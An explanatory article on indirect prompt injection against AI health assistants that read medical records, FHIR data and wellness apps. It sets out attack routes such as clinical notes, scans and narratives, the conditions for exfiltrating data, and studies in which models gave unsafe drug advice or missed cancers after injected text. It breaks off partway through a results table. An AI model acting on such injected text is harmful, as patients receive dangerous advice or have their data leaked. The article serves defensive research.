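# Indirect prompt injection through connected health records and wellness apps

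## What connected health assistants are and how outside text can steer them

A connected health assistant is an AI assistant that can read a person's medical records or wellness data and may also use other tools, such as email or a calendar. The user's question, the developer's instructions and whatever the software fetches from the record all reach its language model as text. Doctors, laboratories and apps write most of that record, and the user writes very little of it. Someone who places a passage there to influence the model can change the assistant's advice or make it disclose data or take actions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

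### What people connect

OpenAI and Anthropic both added health connections to their general assistants in January 2026. On 7 January, OpenAI offered a dedicated health space in ChatGPT to a small group of early users. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. On 23 July, OpenAI began rolling out a redesigned version to adults in the United States on free and paid plans, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) put the weekly figure at more than 300 million. Neither announcement gives the number of people who have connected a record, which is presumably much smaller.

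Anthropic launched its connected health assistant days after OpenAI launched its first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, reported on 11 January that paying US subscribers could link Claude to HealthEx, a startup that gathers a patient's records in one place, and to Function Health, which arranges lab tests and helps interpret them. Claude's iPhone app gained a link to Apple Health in the week of 22 January, according to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026).

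The two assistants now draw on much the same material. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the product's help page, and Anthropic's announcement and connector directory list these sources:

| Kind of source | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Patient portals of supported US providers; One Medical | HealthEx |
| Health data on the phone | Apple Health; Android Health Connect | Apple Health; Android Health Connect |
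| Lab services | Function Health | Function Health |
| Documents | Uploaded files | Health Data Avatar |
| Fitness and nutrition apps | Apps that share data with Apple Health or Health Connect, such as Oura, Garmin, Strava and MyFitnessPal | Connectors such as Strava and athletedata |

Apple Health and Health Connect collect data from other sources, so ChatGPT can receive data from a sleep tracker or food diary that the user never linked to it directly. They can also hold medical records. Google's *Get started with Health Connect* explains that a newly connected app can normally read only the last 30 days of data and anything added later, but this limit does not apply to health records, so with permission the app can read the whole medical history. Documents are the least uniform source. The connector described in Anthropic's *Health Data Avatar (HDA)* converts handwritten letters, prescriptions,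 scans and clinical notes into text that Claude can search.

### One question, from the user's words to the answer

Suppose a Claude subscriber wants to know how her cholesterol has changed over the past two years. She has already verified her identity with HealthEx and linked her patient portals to it. According to the health-industry events company HLTH (2026), HealthEx collects her records through interfaces built on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard for exchanging health records between systems.

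HealthEx connects to Claude through a connector, which is software that lets an assistant read from or act in an outside service. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Under MCP, the outside service runs a program called a server, which provides tools the model can use. HealthEx provides nine tools, listed in Anthropic's *HealthEx*, including get_lab_results, get_medications and search_health_data.

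When the subscriber types her question, the Claude app passes it to the model along with descriptions of these tools. The model cannot open the record itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names get_lab_results and fills in the details specified in the tool's definition. The app may ask her to approve the request, or she may have approved such requests in advance; the official Model Context Protocol documentation leaves that choice to the application. The app then forwards the request to the HealthEx server, which returns the matching lab results.

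Those results go into the model's context, which is all the text it works from when it composes a reply, along with the subscriber's question and the developer's instructions. The model might make a second call before answering, perhaps to check whether she started a cholesterol drug in the same period. If a lab comment or a visit note came back with the numbers, it also goes into the context.

How much of the record reaches the model depends on the design. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes two common designs for wearable data. In one, a connector puts the full export into the model's context. In the other, a tool server lets the model fetch anything its credentials reach, so the whole record is "one call away". HealthEx uses the second design, although users can restrict which categories Claude may see. Kahn reports that, within those limits, Claude requests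 only the kinds of information most likely to bear on the question and asks the user before looking further back. This is sensible for privacy, but it relies on the model's own choices, which an attacker's text is meant to steer.

According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can also produce "proactive updates" without a question from the user when new medical records sync or a new trend appears in the data.

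### What counts as indirect prompt injection

The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a language model was the person typing into it. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could place text, called the injected text, where an application was likely to retrieve it. That text could then control the model while someone else was using it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4.

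In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, describe a user who types a command that overrides a hospital system's instructions and obtains confidential information about other patients. They treat jailbreaking as a related but separate attack, in which a user gets around the model's own safeguards, for instance by presenting a request for unsafe medical advice as fiction. In their example of indirect injection, which is closest to the situation here, a documentation system processes an imported clinical note that contains embedded instructions.

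These distinctions affect who gets hurt. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse it with jailbreaking dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor. With a connected health assistant, the attack harms the user, who has done nothing unusual.

Data that is merely false differs from prompt injection. OpenAI warns that a connected record may still list a medication after the patient has stopped taking it. An assistant that relies on the outdated entry may give poor advice, but nobody put the entry there to influence the assistant, and a hurried doctor could make the same mistake.

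### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A website takes what a visitor types into a form, such as a name, and inserts it into a command in SQL, the language of database queries. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, a badly built site runs it. Both attacks get a system to treat supplied data as an instruction.

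The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection misleading. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, points out that SQL injection has a proper fix. In a parameterized query, the developer defines the command beforehand and sends the visitor's entry separately, so the database engine can never interpret that entry as a command, whatever it contains. This works because a database handles commands and values differently.

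A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the subscriber's question and a lab comment are all parts of that sequence, and the model has no way to enforce a difference between them. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some more weight than others. This makes the model less likely to obey a command planted in a lab comment, but the model still has to interpret the labels as input, and training doesn't guarantee that it will respect them when an attack is worded differently. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers some evidence from inside the models. How strongly a model internally represented a planted command as the user's own words predicted whether the attack would succeed.

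David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is, and advises designers to limit the damage instead. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked by a less privileged party into using its privileges on that party's behalf.

### Injected text that orders and injected text that argues

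Most of the discussion so far concerns text that tells the model what to do, which can be called an instructing injection. In David C's example, a job applicant's CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it. A careful human reader who came across that text would see at once that it did not belong.

Health records can also contain a persuading injection, which argues for a false conclusion without giving an order, for example in the form of a clinical note. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of medical question-answering systems, includes a case in which a detectable viral load puts a newborn at high risk of HIV infection. An injected note gave a wrong interpretation of the case. After a checking step removed the note, the system recommended preventive treatment with the drug zidovudine.

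*The Model Knows Better* studies misleading notes as prompt injection, though one could fairly call them falsified data. They do not strictly meet David C's description of indirect prompt injection, which requires the system to treat the attacker's text as an instruction. There is still a good practical reason to include them, because the attacker, the route into the record and the victim can all be the same as in an attack that uses instructions, with only the wording changed. The border with false data remains blurred. A forged lab value misstates a fact, while a persuading injection supplies reasoning and works if the model adopts it in place of what the rest of the record supports.

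The form of an injection matters a great deal for defense. Software that looks for commands where they don't belong may detect an injection that gives the model instructions. An injection that tries to persuade the model is harder to detect because it looks like the ordinary clinical opinion in a medical record, and a model that ignored all such opinion would be of little use to the patient.

### Three harms and what each requires

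Greshake and colleagues listed many threats, from fraud to self-spreading malware. For a connected health assistant, these fall into three groups: wrong advice, disclosure of private data and unwanted actions. An attacker needs different things for each.

Injection attacks that aim to disclose private data need the most conditions in place. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of three conditions that must be present at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A connected health assistant has the private data by definition, and it has the untrusted content whenever the record includes text that an attacker could have influenced. The third condition depends on what else the user has connected. An email tool meets it, but Willison notes that loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link to click can also carry information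 out.

MCP makes such combinations easy because it encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. In a benign travel example from the protocol's documentation, the application shows the model the tools of every connected server together, so a prompt from one server can lead the model to call a tool on another. Data from a read-only health connector can therefore still be disclosed through another server's tool. Kodathala and colleagues distinguish exposure, meaning personal data that enters the model's context, from leakage, meaning data that reaches an output where it does not belong. An attacker who wants disclosure has to turn exposure into leakage.

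Injected text can cause an unwanted action only if the assistant has a tool that can change something. As a rule of thumb for the worst case, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. Goh and colleagues warn that in a hospital system, this could mean altered patient records. Consumer products can do less. OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot edit a provider's records or write to Apple Health, but it can act through other plugins, for example by sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. The athletedata connector for Claude can send workouts to the user's watch.

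An attacker can do harm this way without triggering a new action. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, separates those that change which actions an assistant takes from those that change only the content of its actions or its reply. For example, a message the user asked for could go to the right person but contain something false. The classification also separates out injections meant to cause a lasting change, such as to the assistant's memory, and so affect later conversations.

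Outside text can lead an assistant to give wrong advice even if the assistant can't send data out or take actions, because the harm comes from the answer itself. An assistant that reads a single uploaded letter and has no other connections is still vulnerable. Greshake and colleagues expected people to rely too much on such answers because models write in a confident, authoritative tone, and thought the risk was greater where the information is hard to verify. This applies to much health use, since someone who asks for an explanation of her lab results often can't check it.

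Willison writes that when researchers reported data theft through injected text in commercial assistants, vendors usually responded by closing the route by which the data left. That can stop the disclosure, but the injected text stays in the context and can still influence the model's answer.

### How studies measure success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which injected text achieves the attacker's aim. Studies differ in what they count as a trial and as a success.

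Suppose testers give a model 100 medical questions, each with a patient record attached, and it answers 80 correctly without any injected text. They then add to each record a passage supporting one particular wrong answer, and 24 of the 80 correct answers change to it. *The Model Knows Better* uses a targeted attack success rate that counts only these changes, as a share of the questions the model first got right, so the rate here would be 24 out of 80, or 30%. If 10 of the other 20 questions also end on the attacker's answer, a study that counted every trial would report 34%, even though the model might have given some of those 10 answers without any attack. In a test of disclosure, success would mean something different, such as a particular file leaving the system. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly.

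The attacker's persistence matters even more than the denominator. Many tests run a fixed set of injected passages against a defense, but an adaptive attacker adjusts the text to the defense or to the system's answers. If a defense lets through 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. An adaptive attacker can do better by using each failure to shape the next attempt.

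In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defenses that rely on how the developer words and arranges the prompt. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted its attacks to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources, following the usual security principle that a defense should hold against someone who knows how it works. It is less clear whether a person placing text in a stranger's medical record would get enough feedback to adapt as well. Even so, a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety, because the defense may block only the attacks its designers already had.

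## Where health records and app data carry text written by others

Medical records usually reach a connected health assistant as FHIR data. FHIR, a standard published by the organization HL7, divides a record into units called resources. An Observation holds a measurement such as a cholesterol result, a Condition holds a diagnosis or other health problem, and a MedicationRequest holds a prescription. A DocumentReference describes a document, often a clinical note, and either contains it or points to it.

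Some fields in a resource accept only a number or a code from an agreed list, while others accept any text. A record's exposure to injected text therefore depends on how much free text it contains, who writes that text, and who handles it before it reaches the model.

### Codes and free text in one record

HL7 illustrates its rules for human-readable text with a short record of a patient's asthma. It is a Condition resource with these parts:

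| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Code system | SNOMED CT, a dictionary of clinical terms |
| Code | 195967001 |
| Display label | Asthma (disorder) |
| Narrative status | generated |
| Narrative | There is a history of Asthma |

Software can look up a clinical code in SNOMED CT and reject it if it isn't there. A code can't contain an instruction or an argument, and neither can a lab value, which consists of a number, a unit such as mg/dL and a code for the test. A falsified number could still mislead the assistant.

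Almost any type of resource may include a narrative, which is a summary in ordinary language. HL7 recommends it so that people can still read a resource when their software can't process the coded fields. The status "generated" means that software wrote the narrative from the structured data. Under other statuses, the narrative may add information that the coded fields lack, including text edited by a person. HL7 sets no limit on the narrative's length. It also allows a resource that contains little besides text, because older systems often stored information that way.

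Programs can also derive codes from text. In HL7's example, a link marks the word "Asthma" in the narrative as the text from which a program derived the code. Coded data is much less useful for carrying an attack than a sentence is, but a code derived from a sentence may be no more accurate than that sentence.

Most of the free text in a record is longer than a one-line narrative, and it has many authors:

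| Kind of text | Where FHIR holds it | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | DocumentReference | Clinicians, sometimes through dictation software |
| Attached letter or scan | Attachment to a resource | Another clinic, a laboratory or the patient |
| Portal message | Communication | The patient and the clinic's staff |
| Questionnaire answers | QuestionnaireResponse | The patient, or someone answering for them |
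| Narrative | Almost any resource | Software, sometimes with a person's edits |

An assistant can't simply ignore this material, because a note may contain the only explanation of why a doctor stopped a drug, and a questionnaire may be the only place where a patient mentioned a symptom.

### From the clinic to the model

A record normally starts in a provider's electronic health record system, whose FHIR interface supplies resources to the applications the patient has authorized. The data often goes to an aggregator next. The HL7 Patient Empowerment Working Group's *Statement on enhancing patient privacy and security* (2021) uses a working definition of an aggregator as any business that collects clinical data from multiple sources. HealthEx fits this definition. Apple Health does not, in the group's view, because it stores the data on the user's device. Finally, a connector passes the data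 to the assistant, which puts it in the model's context.

Text can spread from one resource to another before it leaves the provider. HL7 lets the narrative of one resource summarize others, so a prescription's narrative may describe the patient, the prescriber and the drug. If someone later corrects the original resource, the summary may not change.

The last steps by which record text reaches a model are easiest to see in open-source software. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs*, Ehtesham, Singh and Kumar (2025) describe a system that connects a language model to a FHIR server through MCP. They tested it on synthetic records. Once the user has chosen a patient, the software fetches the patient's conditions, medications, observations and procedures, summarizes each resource, and sends the combined summaries to the model in a prompt.

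The sample prompt gives the patient's name, two conditions and two medications, with no author or date. The system attaches references to its answers, so a user can trace a statement to its source, but only after the model has read the text. The software also takes the names of drugs and lab tests from text fields in the resources, so even the structured part of the record reaches the model as text.

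Harder questions require an agent to read more. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors, using de-identified patient records on a FHIR server. The tasks required an average of 27 tool calls each. The agents could search clinical notes as well as lab results, and the software added the resources returned by each search to the model's context. An agent working through a long history therefore reads text from many authors before it reaches a conclusion.

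These agents did a doctor's work and could create prescriptions, referrals and messages to patients. A consumer assistant can do less to the record but reads much the same material.

### Titles and notes in wellness data

Wellness data contains far less free text than health records. Step counts, heart rates and sleep records are mostly numbers with units and times, and the exceptions are titles and notes. In Google's Health Connect, for example, an exercise or sleep session can have a title and notes, and a nutrition entry can have a name. The user normally types these or accepts a default from the app, such as "Morning Run".

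The route is usually shorter too. Either an app writes the entry to the phone's health store and the assistant reads it there with the user's permission, or a connector fetches it from the fitness service. Health Connect identifies the app that wrote each entry, but not the person who wrote its text.

A workout title enters the model's context just as a clinical note does, but leaving out the title does very little harm to the assistant's answers. The assistant can compare a month of running distances without knowing what the user called each run, whereas a summary of someone's cancer treatment could be seriously incomplete without the clinical notes.

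### Who may read the record

HL7's *FHIR Security* begins by stating that FHIR "is not a security protocol". FHIR relies on a separate security system to identify users, control what they may do and log what happens. HL7 provides or recommends several tools for that system, and each has some relevance to injected text.

A patient who links an app to a provider's portal normally signs in and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. For example, the scope patient/Observation.rs lets an app read and search one patient's observations. HL7's *Smart App Launch* (2023) sets out this process, which builds on OAuth 2.0, a general standard that lets one service use an account at another without receiving the password.

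Scopes can be narrower than that. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*, part of a draft guide for US health systems, includes a scope for laboratory results alone, which certified systems must support. The equivalent scope for clinical notes is only recommended. If a system doesn't offer it, an app that needs the notes has to request access to documents in general.

A scope limited to lab results protects the assistant by keeping clinical notes away from it. But scopes select whole resources, not individual fields, so a lab result can still arrive with its narrative. Removing the narrative takes additional software, such as a broker that withholds free text. HL7's draft also warns that people often accept every scope if the screen offers a "select all" option, so it advises developers to request only what their app needs.

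Grahame Grieve, who created FHIR, describes scopes in a post on his Health Intersections blog, *#FHIR DevDays* (2019), as a language in which a user authorizes an application. Scopes can't give the application any access that the user lacks. They address the problem of an app trying to read too much, but in indirect prompt injection, the assistant may be authorized to read the note containing the instructions that manipulate it.

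Security labels add finer control. They are tags on a resource or bundle of resources that specify how the receiving system should handle it. HL7's *Security Labels* gives examples such as "restricted" and "delete after use". Access-control software uses these labels to determine which resources to return and what conditions to attach. The labels work best when all parties have agreed in advance to honor them, which is more likely among hospitals than between a hospital and an app a patient has just installed.

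FHIR has an AuditEvent resource for audit records, and HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires systems to keep audit logs. If a patient received dangerous advice, a good log could show which notes the assistant had retrieved, but it wouldn't have stopped the assistant from following them. Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data* adds that a log is of little use if every request comes from one shared service account, because investigators can't tell which agent acted for which patient.

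Health Samurai sells a FHIR platform, and its article promotes a security layer that runs in front of that platform. The company argues that FHIR's authorization rules govern who may read a resource but not what the reader does next, and that they don't account for a reader that is a model. Despite this commercial interest, its description of the gap agrees with HL7's own documents. The article lists clinical notes, scanned documents and portal messages as text that an attacker can influence.

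### Who wrote the text

Some security labels, such as HL7's "patient reported" and "clinician asserted", describe where information came from. A developer could use them to tell an assistant that a symptom comes from the patient's questionnaire and a diagnosis from a doctor.

The Provenance resource is more detailed. HL7's *Resource Provenance* describes it as a record of who did what to a resource, and when. Each record must identify at least one resource and at least one person, organization or device involved in creating or changing that resource. It can also include the sources they used and a digital signature, which makes later changes to signed data detectable.

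An assistant can rely on a Provenance resource only as far as it can trust the application that wrote it, which is normally the same application that created or changed the data. The resource may also not exist. In *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI*, Vreeman (2025), HL7's chief AI officer, acknowledges that nearly everyone agrees provenance matters, but that organizations have shown little enthusiasm for standardizing it and build their own methods internally. Provenance information kept that way is unlikely to reach a patient's assistant in a form it can use.

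Perfect provenance would show that a particular doctor signed a note on a particular day, which would expose a crude forgery. But a genuine note may include text from an outside letter, and its author may be mistaken or malicious. Developers should use authorship as evidence of whether to trust a note, but it doesn't determine how a model will respond to the text.

### What counts as dangerous content

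HL7 also allows basic formatting, links and images in a narrative, but not scripts, forms or frames, in order to keep out active content, meaning anything a browser would run. In *Please secure your #FHIR API and Apps* (December 2021), John Moehrke, co-chair of HL7's security working group, announced an addition to FHIR's security text, under which systems should ensure, among other things, that nobody can inject active script into a narrative.

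This protects against a different type of injection. The dangers HL7 describes arise when software displays a record. For example, a script might steal a clinician's login cookie, or an image on an outside server might reveal when someone opened the record. An English sentence addressed to a language model is not active content in this sense, so it complies with the formatting rules however harmful its effect on the model might be.

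One item on HL7's security page comes closer. It recommends validating all input to make sure it doesn't contain "content that would cause unwanted system behavior", and testing systems with injection attacks. Read broadly, this includes prompt injection. But it doesn't explain how to recognize such content in a clinical note, and ordinary validation, which checks whether data is well formed, can accept a well-formed note that misleads a model.

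HL7 wrote the core of these rules before people began connecting their records to language models, so the gap is understandable. It also looks likely to persist for a while, because the narrative rules in HL7's working draft of the next major version, FHIR R6, are essentially the same as those in R4, from 2018.

### "Playing with FHIR"

Security rules also depend on the companies that apply them. Between March and September 2021, the security researcher Alissa Knight tested five FHIR interfaces. Two belonged to electronic health record vendors, two to data aggregators and one to an app developer. Developers had built 48 apps on these interfaces, which drew on data from more than 25,000 healthcare providers and insurers.

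Knight (2021), in *Playing with FHIR*, reported no vulnerabilities in the two record vendors' interfaces. Through the other three interfaces, she could use her own patient login to reach over four million patient and clinician records.

The failures were basic. Servers confirmed that a user had logged in but didn't check whether the requested record belonged to that user. One aggregator didn't separate the databases of apps it had built for different healthcare providers. In another case, the server sent every patient's record to the phone and left the app to hide all but the user's own. Knight examined 15 mobile apps for embedded secrets and found access keys or tokens in the code of eight.

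One medication app also let her change other patients' records, including their drug doses. This finding bears most directly on connected health assistants because it shows that data can change after it leaves the clinic. An assistant that reads from an aggregator therefore relies on the aggregator's security as well as the clinic's.

Knight thought attackers would target aggregators because these companies hold data from many providers and protect it less well. The law contributes to this weaker protection. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. When a patient sends a record to an independent app, HIPAA generally stops applying and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) becomes the main federal regulator. Knight considered the FTC's oversight much lighter than oversight under HIPAA.

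Approov, which sells security products for apps and their interfaces, paid for the study, and Knight said openly that the report was meant to show the value of the company's product. She didn't name the companies with vulnerabilities, so outsiders can't check her results, and three interfaces are a small sample. Still, people with reason to defend FHIR accepted the findings. Grieve called the report useful work and the flaws "very basic house-keeping stuff" in his post *Security Vulnerabilities in FHIR implementations* (Health Intersections, 2021). He objected to press coverage that implied every FHIR app was insecure. He also noted that the report left unclear whether the aggregators worked for providers under HIPAA or directly for patients.

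HL7's Patient Empowerment group invited Knight to two of its meetings in October 2021 and then drafted a letter to HL7's policy committee. It worried that health organizations would use the findings as an excuse to withhold records from patients, and it insisted that patients should have both access and security. The draft made five recommendations for government agencies:

- Include penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, in the federal certification program for health software.
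- Support a coordinated process for researchers to report vulnerabilities.
- Check whether certification guidance covers the flaws that Knight found.
- Write guidance on how apps join the system, what consent screens show and how to label trusted apps.
- Have the FTC give priority to enforcing its breach notification rule against app companies and aggregators outside HIPAA.

These measures would make it harder for an outsider to read or alter someone's record. They wouldn't prevent an attack through text that arrives legitimately, such as a letter that a clinic scans into the file. Knight's study involved no language models, so it is evidence about the security of the data chain but not about how an assistant would react to the text it receives.

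### Standards work on AI since 2025

HL7's main response to AI so far concerns data that AI has helped to produce. The *General Guidance* from its AI Transparency on FHIR project went to ballot in January 2026 and sets out four levels of documentation. The simplest is a tag, AIAST, which marks a whole resource or a single field as "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The other levels use the Provenance resource to record which model was involved, what data and prompt it received, and how people and AI systems shared the work.

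In one of its examples, a provider receives a patient's lab results as a PDF, and an AI system creates a Patient resource and one or more Observations from it. The results now look like any other coded data, although a model extracted them from a document that someone else wrote. The tag records that fact for the next reader, which might be another AI system.

HL7 notes that the AIAST tag doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the AI's work. The fullest level of documentation would help investigators reconstruct what a model had read, but according to the guide, it is verbose and may not be worth maintaining after a model's initial use. The main limitation is that the project documents AI's influence on the record, which is the reverse of what happens in indirect prompt injection.

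HL7 is still developing its *AI Transparency on FHIR* guide, whose working version is now numbered 1.0.0 and marked "trial use". HL7's *Changes* lists stronger guidance on labeling among the revisions since the ballot. HL7 also plans to look at how models connect to tools. Vreeman wrote in November 2025 that he expected "active" work on adapting MCP to FHIR.

*Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, part of the US government's online guidance on health data standards, already explains that developers can layer MCP on top of a FHIR interface. A tool call might then read a FHIR resource, search for several or propose a change.

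Under the guidance, developers should decide which types of resource an AI system can reach, how far back in time it can look, and whether it may only read data or may also suggest and make changes. The guidance also recommends logs that link each request to a particular user, agent and organization. In one example, an AI agent may propose a medical order, but a person has to sign it. According to the guidance, methods for establishing an agent's identity and delegating authority to it are still evolving, as is their fit with HIPAA and the FDA's guidance on medical software.

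Limiting the data an assistant can see and the operations it can perform helps against injected text, although the guidance doesn't discuss such text. An assistant that can see only a year of lab results reads less outside text, and injected text can't make an assistant place an order if it lacks that ability. These limits help less when a patient wants an explanation of a specialist's letter, because the assistant has to read the letter, including any text meant to steer it.

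## Experiments on whether injected text changes medical advice

In several experiments, researchers added misleading or malicious text to medical questions and checked whether a language model's answers changed. The answers often changed, but how often depended on the text's position, its content and the model. The experiments also differ considerably in how closely they resemble an assistant reading a patient's record.

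### Text added to the patient's own message

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a model over six turns. The patient describes a complaint, asks for a treatment at the third turn, receives a recommendation at the fourth, and then asks whether it is safe. The researchers tried to induce bad advice ranging from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which can cause birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

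In half of the dialogues, software added text to the patient's third message before the model received it. For the less dangerous substances, the added text fitted the patient's situation and made the substance sound like a reasonable choice. For most of the very dangerous ones, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines and attributed them to reputable sources.

The team tested three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through each scenario three times with the added text and three times without it, for a total of 216 dialogues. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with added text (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without it. All six failed attacks were against Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide every time. By the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation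 still stood in 75 of the 108 dialogues with added text.

In October 2025 the team ran the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three flagship models. This time the software put hidden instructions in front of the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four. In Claude's remaining run, the injected content appeared in an early reply and the model then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the runs without an attack. Five runs of one scenario are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%.

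These numbers are weaker evidence about connected records than they might seem, because the added text arrived inside the user's message rather than from a record. Simulated malicious software, such as a compromised browser extension, put it there. Developers train models to act on what the user asks and to give less weight to text that a tool returns, so an attack through the user's message should be easier. Software in that position could presumably also change the answer on the patient's screen without involving the model. Newer models have since replaced all six that the team tested.

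Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, came closer to real records in using summaries of about 200 real hospital discharge notes. Under attack, the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 88% to 6%, and the share for whom it recommended a dangerous drug combination rose from 1% to 61%. GPT-4o did no better than the older GPT-4. But the malicious instruction was in the developer's part of the prompt, not in the notes. The experiment therefore resembles a dishonest company building a health chatbot on someone else's model more than an attacker planting a note in a patient's record.

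### Text hidden in medical images

Patients upload scans and photographed letters as well as text. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested whether words hidden in a medical image could make a model overlook cancer. They asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides.

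The injected text was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The researchers put it in the written prompt, in the image itself, or in an image shown just before it. Some versions used tiny or low-contrast letters that a person would be unlikely to notice.

The models missed many lesions even without an attack, so the team measured attack success as the increase in the miss rate when text was injected. GPT-4o missed 22% of lesions normally and 89% under attack, an attack success rate of 67%. The attack success rate was 51% for Reka Core, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33% for Claude 3 Opus.

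Hiding the text made the attack less effective on some models. Faint or tiny letters worked about as well as large, clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast cut the share of missed lesions from 69% to 14% with Claude 3 Opus, and from 58% to 33% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text in the preceding image also had less effect than text in the image under discussion.

This experiment is closer to indirect prompt injection because much of the injected text was in the data, where an outside imaging center could have put it. However, it tested few cases, and the models are old. The models were also given single images with no patient history, whereas a connected assistant might find a biopsy report that contradicts the claim of a healthy organ.

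### Unsafe advice in retrieved documents

In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) put the attack in a document that the model consults. Most of the benchmark's 9,697 items are harmless or ambiguous questions for comparison. In 582 items, the model receives a clinical question and retrieved documents, at least one of which contains unsafe advice, for example as a guideline update. Another 644 items put the attack in the user's message.

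The model answers in its own words, and a second model scores the answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4. The harm score is useful because an answer can follow the injected text without doing much damage. Citing a bogus guideline but staying vague about treatment is a failure, though a less serious one than giving a dangerous dose.

The team tested 13 open models, seven general and six medical. With the attack in a document and no defense, 53% to 92% of answers scored 2 or higher (moderate harm or worse), depending on the model. The share scoring 3 or higher (severe harm) ranged from 2% to 64%. The two shares can differ widely for the same model. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, gave at least moderately harmful answers in 59% of cases but severely harmful ones in under 2%.

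Attacks in the user's message did more damage, with severe harm in 64% to 98.5% of cases, although those items also used different questions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a platform for attacking AI agents in simulated environments, also reports that in medicine, direct injection succeeded more often than injection through clinical notes or tool outputs for most of the models and agent frameworks tested. This is another reason to be careful with the 94.4% from the *JAMA Network Open* study. Indirect attacks still worked on the platform's medical agents, which readily accepted instructions to override a patient's allergy, apparently as plausible clinical judgment, but firmly refused explicit requests for personal information.

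The rates in *MPIB* are rough. The percentages imply 64 document attacks per model in the test portion, so the 2% for severe harm is a single answer. The scoring model also returned unusable output in 27% of its judgments on attacked items. The researchers counted those as unsafe, which is defensible for a safety test but raises the rates. Two clinicians who scored a sample of answers agreed with each other fairly well, but that doesn't show they would agree with the scoring model. When a different model did the scoring, the ranking of models on document attacks changed considerably in one of two comparisons.

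*The Model Knows Better* includes a run of the same 582 items on a much newer open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B gave answers of at least moderate harm in 29% of cases, a lower rate than any of the original 13 models. Newer models may well give fewer harmful answers, but the prompts and the scoring model also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### One false sentence beside an exam question

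*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It uses 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, most in the style of licensing exams. A model wrote a false but plausible sentence in favor of each wrong option. The tested model first answers the plain question, then answers it again with one of the false sentences added. The attack succeeds if a correct answer becomes incorrect.

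Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the attack success rate was 51.5%. Most of the changed answers matched the option that the false sentence supported. Models switched to that option in 45.4% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

The benchmark also varies who appears to be making the claim. This table gives results for the higher reasoning setting of each commercial model and for the three open models:

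| Model | Correct without attack | Attack success, all sources | Claim from the patient | Claim from an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 36.1% | 6.0% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 39.9% | 12.1% | 49.6% |
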